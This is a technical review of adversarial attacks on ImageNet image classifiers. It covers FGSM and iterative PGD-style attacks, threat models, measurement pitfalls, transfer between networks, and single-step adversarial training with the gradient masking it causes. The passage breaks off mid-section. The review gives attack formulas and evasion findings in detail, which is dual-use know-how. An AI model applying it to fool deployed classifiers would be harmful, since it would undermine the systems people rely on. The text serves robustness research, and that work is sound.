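# Single-step attacks on ImageNet classifiers and the defences against them, including randomised input layers

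## Image classifiers, small perturbations and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a photograph that somebody has deliberately altered, so slightly that a person sees no difference, to make the classifier pick the wrong category. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced one of the quickest ways to make such an image, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel value by the same small amount after a single calculation. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but few have lasted. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect." The error is usually in how robustness was measured, which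 is harder to do correctly than it looks.

### ImageNet, the loss and its gradient

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million hand-labelled photographs. Nearly all robustness work uses the subset from a yearly competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. This subset has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so robustness studies mostly use the validation images.

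Each photograph carries one label, even when it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a classifier cannot know which fruit the annotators had in mind. The competition therefore scored top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the classifier's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess and is the usual measure in work on attacks. By top-5 accuracy, the problem looked close to solved within a decade. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning top-5 error rates that fall from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

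Inception v3, a network that many early ImageNet attack papers used, takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. From these it computes a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

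Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's internal weights. To know which way to adjust them, the training program computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The same calculation can be done for the image, with the weights held fixed. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 268,203 pixel values, and the sign of each derivative shows whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss.

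### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image that the network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would make it output a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. An exact search is impractical for a neural network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the loss and the size of the change. They made AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 competition, classify a range of photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white.

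Random noise does far less damage, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Still, a claim of robustness needs a limit on size, since an attacker with no limit could simply paste in a picture of something else. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a maximum-norm budget ε, the attacker may alter every value in the image but none by more than ε. The root-mean-square distance, a form of the ℓ2 norm, averages over the image instead:

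$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and n is the number of values in each. The 0.0065 for AlexNet is a distance of this kind, equal to about 1.7 steps on the usual 0–255 scale for pixel values.

The root-mean-square distance never exceeds the maximum norm, and the two are equal when every value moves by the same amount. But a root-mean-square budget is looser than a maximum-norm budget of the same size, because the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values. Moving 1% of the values by 0.3 and leaving the rest alone gives a root-mean-square distance of 0.03. Some papers leave out the division by n, which multiplies the figure by the square root of n, about 518 for an Inception v3 input, so an ℓ2 budget is hard to interpret without knowing which version a paper uses.

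Papers state maximum-norm budgets either in steps out of 255 or as fractions of a pixel range scaled from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses steps and reports accuracy at budgets from 2 to 16. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which proposed the defence that resizes and pads each image at random, does the same at budgets of 2, 5 and 10. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the 0-to-1 scale and gives 0.031, explained as 8/256. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) gives 4/255 as 0.015, but the rounding differences are harmless.

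| Budget ε out of 255 | As a fraction of 1 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0078 | Smallest budget in Kurakin and colleagues and in Xie and colleagues |
| 4 | 0.0157 | ImageNet experiments in *When NAS Meets Robustness* |
| 8 | 0.0314 | Attack on random resizing and padding by Athalye and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.0392 | Largest budget in Xie and colleagues |
| 16 | 0.0627 | Largest budget in the accuracy tables of Kurakin and colleagues |

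Real attackers do not have to stay within such a budget. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited and matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, although passing the test does not guarantee any further robustness.

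### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model is the set of assumptions behind a claim that a defence works, and it includes the attacker's goal as well as the budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the particular wrong answer that the attacker chose. The difference is large on ImageNet because many classes are similar. An attack that changes the label from German shepherd to Doberman counts as an untargeted success, though Athalye and colleagues doubt that it means much. They therefore picked target classes at random, which makes the attacker's job strictly harder. For a defence, resistance to untargeted attacks is a stronger claim than resistance to targeted ones.

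In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues base this assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public except a key that its owner can easily replace. They make one exception: if a defence draws fresh random numbers for every image, the attacker knows their distribution but not the numbers drawn.

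In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model computes adversarial examples on a different model and uses them against the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with different settings or networks trained on different images. Transfer attacks are also useful for testing defences, because they do not rely on the defended model's gradients. A defence may make those gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking.

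Carlini and colleagues put the most emphasis on adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence after it has been completely specified. They argue that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because those attacks were developed against older defences.

### The iterative attack

FGSM takes one step of size ε. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. The version in Kurakin and colleagues, the basic iterative method, starts from the clean image X and repeats the update

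$$X_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_k, y))\big\}$$

where J is the loss, y the true label and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, up or down. Clip pulls any value that has strayed too far back to within ε of where it began.

Suppose ε is 4, α is 1 and a pixel value starts at 100. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 101, 102, 103 and 104; a fifth step would take it to 105, but clipping returns it to 104. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value moves back down. The advantage of iterating is that it allows this correction, which a single large step cannot make. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps when ε is 4 and 20 when ε is 16. Athalye and colleagues later used between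 100 and 10,000 steps. A targeted attack replaces y with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard iterative attack, is nearly the same procedure. It differs mainly in starting from a random point inside the perturbation budget, as Carlini and colleagues note.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and their denominators

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Finding the worst possible image within the budget is usually intractable for a large network, so robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it. Partly for this reason, researchers now commonly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

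Two robust accuracies can also differ because they were measured on different images. Kurakin and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images, on which their Inception v3 had a clean accuracy of 78.4% top-1 and 94.0% top-5. (Later classifiers do better than these 2016 figures.) Xie and colleagues saw little point in attacking an image that the network already gets wrong, so they chose 5,000 validation images that all four of their networks classified correctly. Their accuracy before any attack was therefore 100%.

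Xie and colleagues report that undefended Inception v3 kept 33.2% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 2/255, measured on images that four networks all classify correctly. Of 1,000 ordinary validation images, the network gets about 780 right before any attack. If 33.2% of those stay correct under attack, 259 remain, so robust accuracy over all 1,000 is 25.9%, about seven points below the reported figure. This conversion is rough because it assumes that no image turns from wrong to right under attack. The images Xie and colleagues used are also probably easier than average, so the true accuracy over all 1,000 may be lower still.

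The measured success rate of a transfer attack can depend heavily on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images on one copy of Inception v3, at 16/255, with an iterative attack that pushes towards the least likely class, and then tested them on a second copy trained from different random initial weights. The second copy misclassified 32% of all the images, but only 13% of those that had fooled the first copy (right before the attack, wrong after it). Most of the 32% is ordinary error, because a network with 78% clean accuracy gets about 220 images in 1,000 wrong without any attack, and 13% of the other 780 adds only about 100.

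### Why ImageNet is harder to defend

Many defences were first tested on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Success on these datasets has been a poor predictor of success on ImageNet, which Athalye and colleagues call "a much harder task than CIFAR-10".

The number of classes partly explains why small perturbations can fool ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog alone, so an untargeted attacker often only needs to make the classifier mistake one breed for a similar one. Image size probably matters too. An Inception v3 input has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and if a network responds roughly linearly to small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, the effects of changing each value slightly add up.

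The third obstacle is the amount of computation required. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, requires new attacked images throughout, and each attack step needs its own pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), the first work to bring PGD training to ImageNet, estimates the total time as ordinary training time multiplied by the number of attack steps, and used 53 machines. A year later, *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) put the slowdown at 3 to 30 times and said that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs could do such training on ImageNet. It proposed a method that needs less computation, which *When NAS Meets Robustness* used in its ImageNet experiments that same year.

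*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) use a "restricted ImageNet", which merges some of the ImageNet classes into a handful of broad groups, such as "dog" and "bird", and drops the rest. Robust accuracy on this dataset is not comparable with robust accuracy on the full 1,000 classes, since confusing two dog breeds no longer counts as an error.

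Perturbation budgets also differ between datasets. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) notes that robust ImageNet models do not withstand untargeted attacks at budgets as large as those used on CIFAR. Most of the CIFAR-10 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined claimed robustness at about 8/255, whereas the experiments in *When NAS Meets Robustness* used 4/255 on ImageNet, which is harder to classify even without an attack.

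## The fast gradient sign method and its effect on undefended ImageNet classifiers

FGSM assumes that the loss is linear in the pixel values within the perturbation budget. If this were exactly true, no other attack within the budget could raise the loss further. It is only roughly true for ImageNet classifiers, so FGSM makes an undefended network misclassify most images, but seldom nearly all of them.

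### The best move against a linear loss

Write g for the gradient of the loss J at the original image x, and η for the change the attacker makes. For small changes,

$$J(x+\eta,\,y) \approx J(x,\,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\eta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while keeping every η_i between −ε and ε. The terms do not affect one another, so the attacker can choose each one separately: +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. That gives the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues:

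$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values.

Suppose an image has only three values, with gradients 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and a maximum-norm budget allows each value to change by up to 2. Changing one value less does not allow a larger change to another, so FGSM changes all three by the full amount, +2, −2 and +2, which raises the linearised loss by 1.42. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that the largest change is 2, would be +2, −0.8 and +0.04, and would raise it by only 1.16.

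FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of pixel values, so the sign step is the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. That budget is four times the largest ImageNet budget in the table above, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them after this change.

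Neural networks also failed, and with high confidence. At the same budget, a maxout network (a neural network with piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. In the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) report that studies have repeatedly found high confidence in the wrong class.

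In one ImageNet example, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to change the label that GoogLeNet, an earlier relative of Inception v3, gave to a photograph. They used an ε of 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to one step out of 255 in pixel value.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If the weights have an average magnitude of m and the image has n values, a sign step of size ε shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n even though each pixel value changes by only ε.

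An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.001 and the attack changes each value by 2/255, each change moves the score by less than 0.00001, but together they move it by 2.1.

A random pattern of the same size, in which each value independently goes up or down by 2/255 with equal probability, has a much smaller effect because most of the contributions cancel. Their total averages zero, and its typical size (standard deviation) is εm√n, or about 0.004. The sign step therefore moves the score √n times as far, or about 518 times for this image size. This is the main reason networks tolerate random noise much larger than an adversarial change.

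The factor of 518 is an upper bound, reached only when all gradient values have the same magnitude. In general, the ratio is the sum of the absolute gradient values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If the values followed a bell curve around zero, it would be about 413. If the gradient were nonzero in only 1% of the image, with equal magnitudes there, the ratio would still be about 52.

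Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the strict form of this claim. Many networks are exactly linear inside each of a huge number of small regions, and the gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries. The paper found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, and that FGSM directions tend to cross more of them than random directions do.

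This shows that the network is not linear all the way to the adversarial image. The dimension argument can still hold, because it requires only that the original gradient keep pointing roughly the right way for most pixel values. The extent to which it does depends on the perturbation budget.

### Variants that aim at a class

FGSM pushes the image away from its true class. Kurakin and colleagues also tested a one-step attack that pushes it towards a specific wrong class. As in a targeted iterative attack, this version replaces the true label with the target label and reverses the sign of the step. The target is either the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image or a class picked at random.

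FGSM and its targeted version act differently on the class scores, which the network converts into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to a class's score is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the label used in the loss. FGSM is therefore meant to lower the true class's score and raise every other score in proportion to its class's probability, which mostly raises the scores of the likeliest wrong classes. The targeted version is meant to raise the target's score and lower every other score in proportion to its class's probability, which mostly lowers the score of the leading class. Both attacks can change the scores only indirectly, through the pixels.

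Another one-step variant replaces the true label with the network's own prediction, so the attacker does not need to know the true label. A different variant maximises the entropy of the predicted probabilities to make the network as uncertain as possible. Two more keep the relative sizes of the gradient values instead of using only their signs.

### One step against several on Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues report that FGSM, which uses a single gradient computation, raised an ImageNet classifier's top-1 error from about 22% on clean images to about 63–69% for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255. The sixteenfold increase in budget changed the error by only about six points.

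The table gives top-1 accuracy for undefended Inception v3 under four attacks. The FGSM row comes from a network at an earlier stage of training (90,000 steps) that had slightly lower clean accuracy, so small differences between that row and the others mean little. A prediction counts as wrong whenever it differs from the true label, even if a targeted attack failed to produce its target label.

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
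|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step, least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, away from true class | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When the attack targets the least likely class, iteration makes a modest difference at a budget of 2, reducing accuracy from 30.8% with a single step to 23.3%. Kurakin and colleagues' rule for the number of steps allows only two or three at that budget. At a budget of 16, accuracy is 29.5% under the single-step attack and 0.7% under the iterative attack with 20 steps.

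The iterative attack that pushes away from the true class did much worse and never reduced accuracy below 25.9%. Later attacks that also use the true label have reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to almost zero at much smaller perturbation budgets, so 25.9% is not a limit for this kind of attack.

### Why a larger single step stops helping

The one-step attack on the least likely class does slightly worse at a budget of 16 than at 8 because it uses the larger budget poorly, not because the network is more robust to larger changes. Every image allowed at a budget of 4 is also allowed at 16, so an attacker with the larger budget could reuse the smaller change and reduce accuracy to 27.2%, which is 2.3 points lower than the attack achieves at 16.

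The trouble is that FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then follows it however far the budget reaches. Adding the next term to the approximation shows what can go wrong. With s for the sign pattern and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

$$J(x+\epsilon s) \approx J(x) + \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, s^{\top} H s$$

The first-order gain in loss grows in proportion to ε, but the second-order correction grows with ε². If the loss bends downwards along the path, the correction is negative, so the total gain peaks and then shrinks as a longer step makes the attack weaker. In a network made of linear regions, the bending comes from jumps in the gradient at the boundaries between regions. An iterative attack is less affected because it can adjust its direction along the way.

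If this explanation is right, one step should be nearly as good as many when the budget is small enough. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, provide a good test. They list maximum-norm budgets of 0.25 and 1 without a unit, but only steps out of 255 fit the results. On an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, FGSM at 0.25/255 left 38.8% accuracy and 20-step PGD left 35.3%. At 1/255, FGSM left 12.2% and PGD left 0.4%. For this network, the linear approximation is good at a quarter of a pixel step and already poor at a whole one. (A quarter step is smaller than an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, so this is a test of the network and not a practical attack.)

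The flattening also appears on CIFAR-10. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports FGSM results for a vision transformer with 97.3% clean accuracy. Accuracy falls to 22.6% at a step size of 8/255 and 16.0% at 16/255, but only to 12.7% at 64/255, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

### Transfer between networks

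Kurakin and colleagues also tested how well FGSM examples transfer between two copies of Inception v3, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the copy they were made on, 56–58% also fooled the other. The figure was 41–46% for the iterative attack away from the true class and 13–15% for the iterative attack towards the least likely class. Transfer rates from the same two copies to Inception v4, a newer network of the same family, were 47–51%, 30–33% and 9–10% respectively.

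Attacks that are better at fooling their source network transfer less well to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the source network's exact weights, though they did not test this. They concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice for an attacker who has no access to the target network's internals.

But FGSM produces fewer examples that fool the source model. On one Inception v3, it caused an error of 65%. About 22 points of this is error on clean images, so FGSM made roughly 430 of the 1,000 images newly wrong, and 56% of these, about 240, transferred. The iterative attack away from the true class caused 78% error, or about 560 newly wrong images, of which 46%, about 260, transferred. The two attacks therefore give an attacker about the same number of usable examples. Their error rates on the second copy over all 1,000 images were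 also similar, at 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack. FGSM has a clear advantage only over the iterative least-likely-class attack, which produced about 100 transferred examples.

A larger perturbation budget may help an attack transfer to another network even when it adds little in a white-box attack on the source network. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16, the number of successes on the source network grew by less than 1%, but the number that transferred grew by more than 20%.

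Later results go against the preference for single-step attacks. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, tested transfer between many newer networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. FGSM images made on the smallest ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, left the next larger ConvNeXt with 62.0% accuracy, while images from an iterative form of FGSM left it with 22.5%. When images made on a small vision transformer were tested on the base-size version, accuracy was 54.8% for FGSM and 39.3% for the iterative form.

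Transfer between different kinds of network was much weaker. FGSM images made on a ResNet-50 left the base vision transformer with 89.1% accuracy, and images from the iterative attack left it with 88.2%. The high transfer rates of 2016 came from pairs of closely related Inception networks, so they overstate what an attacker could expect without knowing the target's design.

### Vision transformers and newer convolutional networks

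Most of the early figures describe convolutional networks, which work from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets distant patches influence one another directly. Çağatan and colleagues included two base-size vision transformers that had learned image features without labels, one through DINO and the other through MoCo v3. At 1/255, FGSM left the DINO network with 22.2% accuracy and the MoCo v3 network with 13.2%, compared with 12.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

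Network design alone does not explain these differences. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO kept only 5.7%, less than the DINO transformer, but one trained with MoCo v3 kept 15.5%, slightly more than the MoCo v3 transformer.

Malik and colleagues compared a wider range of designs at a larger budget. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Çağatan and colleagues. Swin is a vision transformer that applies attention within local windows, and VMamba is a state-space model that scans image patches in sequence.

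| Source | Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çağatan and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 12.2% at 1/255 | 0.4% at 1/255 |
| | Vision transformer, DINO | 78.0% | 22.2% at 1/255 | 8.6% at 1/255 |
| | Vision transformer, MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 13.2% at 1/255 | 1.1% at 1/255 |
| Malik and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 30.5% at 8/255 | 0.1% at 4/255 |
| | ConvNeXt, base | 97.8% | 51.3% at 8/255 | 0.2% at 4/255 |
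| | Vision transformer, base | 97.5% | 24.2% at 8/255 | 0.1% at 4/255 |
| | Swin, base | 97.6% | 54.8% at 8/255 | 0.7% at 4/255 |
| | VMamba, base | 98.0% | 51.2% at 8/255 | 0.4% at 4/255 |

The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Malik and colleagues' 5,000 images appear to be easier than average, since their networks classify about 97% of them correctly before any attack but only 75–84% of the full validation set. PGD at 1/255 left ResNet-50 with 29.7% accuracy in their test and 0.4% in the other, a gap too large for the choice of images to explain. The two groups probably used differently trained networks or different attack settings, so architecture alone is not enough to predict accuracy under attack.

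Without any defence, the newer designs ConvNeXt, Swin and VMamba all keep more than 50% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but PGD reduces each of them to below 1% at 4/255. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so FGSM overestimates their robust accuracy at 8/255 by at least 50 points. The differences between designs under FGSM may mostly reflect how quickly the gradient changes as the image moves away from its starting point.

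Rankings based on FGSM also change with the budget and the models compared. *SATA* (2024), which proposes a way to make vision transformers more robust, reports that Swin was more accurate than DeiT (a vision transformer trained more efficiently) on clean images but much less robust under both FGSM and PGD at a budget of 1. In Malik and colleagues' tests at 8/255, however, Swin kept far more accuracy under FGSM than plain vision transformers did.

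More recent measurements show the same gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) used ordinary DeiT networks as a baseline on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The tiny, small and base networks had accuracies of 18.8%, 40.7% and 45.4% under FGSM, but only 0.1%, 0.8% and 1.6% under the multi-step attack PGD. Having fewer classes makes the task easier than full ImageNet, so the drop from FGSM to PGD is more informative than the accuracies themselves.

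### Models that connect images and text

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, has no fixed list of classes. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a defence for CLIP, explains that the user writes a short description of each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description whose internal representation is most similar to the image's. An attacker can convert the similarities into class probabilities and compute a loss and its gradient for every pixel value, so FGSM applies without modification. *ATAC* calls CLIP "highly vulnerable" to adversarial attacks.

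*ReACT-CLIP* (2026), another defence, reports that undefended CLIP keeps 2.9% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 on DTD, a collection of texture photographs. Because DTD is not ImageNet, this result does not show whether CLIP is more vulnerable than the networks above, but it gives no reason to think that training on captions protects a model.

Some newer models write an answer in words instead of choosing a class. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) adapts FGSM to these models by raising the average loss over the words of a reference answer, and then checks whether the model still generates a matching answer. Accuracy under this test is not equivalent to classification accuracy, because a model can change its wording and still identify the image correctly.

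## Training on single-step examples and the robustness it only seems to give

Adversarial training teaches a network the correct labels of attacked images, and it needs new images throughout because every change to the weights also changes the gradients. In its usual form, the aim is to find weights θ that keep the loss low even on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

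Here δ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is intractable for a large network, so training uses the result of an attack instead. Single-step adversarial training uses FGSM or another one-step attack, which requires one extra gradient per image. Multi-step training gets closer to the maximum but takes several times as much computation. On ImageNet, single-step training at first produced networks that withstood single-step attacks but few others. It later gave real robustness, but only for small perturbation budgets.

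### The ImageNet training algorithm of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each of which handled 32 images at a time. In every batch, the program replaced 16 images with attacked versions and left the other 16 clean. They found this mixture important for networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the batch. The loss gave the attacked images a smaller weight λ:

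$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}J(X_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{\text{attacked}}J(X_i^{adv},y_i)\Big)$$

With m = 32 images, k = 16 of them attacked and λ = 0.3, the denominator is 20.8. The attacked images contribute 4.8 of that, or 23% of the total weight. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had replaced whole batches with attacked images, but mixing clean and attacked images worked better on ImageNet.

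The attack was the one-step method that pushes an image towards the least likely class. Training at one fixed budget made networks robust only at that budget, so the program drew a new one for every image. Each budget was the absolute value of a sample from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16, so about half of the training images had a budget below 5. The first 10,000 training steps used only clean images, and training ended after about 150,000 steps.

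The table gives top-1 accuracy for the resulting network, with the undefended network's accuracy in brackets.

| Test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 77.6% (78.4%) | 73.5% (30.8%) | 74.0% (27.2%) | 74.5% (27.2%) | 73.9% (29.5%) |
| Iterative, least likely class | 77.4% (78.3%) | 29.1% (23.3%) | 7.5% (5.5%) | 3.0% (1.8%) | 1.5% (0.7%) |
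| Iterative, away from true class | 77.4% (78.3%) | 30.0% (31.4%) | 25.2% (28.1%) | 23.5% (26.4%) | 23.2% (25.9%) |

Under the one-step attack, accuracy rose from about 30% to about 74%, close to the clean level, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A network two blocks deeper did slightly better, with 78.1% on clean images and at least 74.4% at every budget.

Almost none of this carried over to iterative attacks. Against the iterative attack that aims at the least likely class, training added 5.8 points at a budget of 2, and 0.8 points at a budget of 16. Against the attack that pushes away from the true class, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended network at all four budgets. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this added no robustness and lowered clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might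 be necessary.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and found that it classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which means the attack corrected more of the network's mistakes than it caused. Accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, compared with 86.2% under FGSM at a budget of 2, 87.6% at 4, 88.7% at 8 and 87.0% at 16.

They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. For example, a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. A network that answers "apple" on the clean image may learn to recognise the pattern FGSM adds for "strawberry", and so answer "strawberry" on the attacked image.

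Two further results support this explanation. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0–73.4% under attack. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because several steps produce a less predictable pattern than one. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found leaking there too, but for only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

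FGSM therefore cannot be used to test networks trained on FGSM, because a high score may reflect how well the network infers the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues recommended one-step attacks that do not use the true label, such as ones that use the network's own prediction instead. This removes the leak but does not make a one-step test reliable. The least-likely-class attack never uses the true label, yet it left accuracy at 73.9%, while its iterative version reduced accuracy to 1.5% under the same perturbation limit.

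The training attack also made a large difference. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on FGSM with the predicted label instead of the true one had 40.0–43.2% accuracy under ordinary FGSM, hardly more than the undefended network's 36.7–40.7%. A network trained on one-step attacks towards a random class had 72.5–76.5%. Training on random noise did not help.

### Two ways to get a low training loss

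In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why robustness to single-step attacks had not extended to multi-step ones. Single-step training minimises the loss on the image that the one-step attack returns, not on the worst image within the budget. A flexible network can achieve a low loss by becoming robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss, or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points in a harmless direction while images with a high loss remain nearby. The training loss is low in both cases, so the procedure does not favour real robustness.

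The second solution is possible because the same weights determine both the classifier and the attack used to train it. This solution is a form of gradient masking that the network learns, whereas some defences mask gradients through their design.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether one-step attacks were weaker, relative to iterative ones, against the adversarially trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues. On 1,000 test images, a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained version. For Inception-ResNet v2, a larger network that they trained in the same way, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%.

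The directions of the two attacks also diverged. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 on ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 after adversarial training, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a flat loss surface, which would leave an attacker almost no gradient to follow, does not explain why the attacks failed. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found that it curved sharply very close to the original image and that the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. The linear term in the expansion given earlier for FGSM had therefore become a poor approximation over a step of 16/255.

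Transfer attacks gave independent evidence of gradient masking. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error of 22.0% on clean images. One-step examples made from its own gradient raised this to 26.6%, whereas examples made on Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%. An attacker who knows everything about a network can also use examples made on another network, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack is a clear sign of masking.

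Perturbations made on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks. They caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations made on ordinary Inception v3. So training had weakened the attack itself, rather than just making the network resistant to a strong attack.

### The attack that starts with a random step

If the misleading curvature lies close to the original image, an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. The attack of Tramèr and colleagues does this in two parts:

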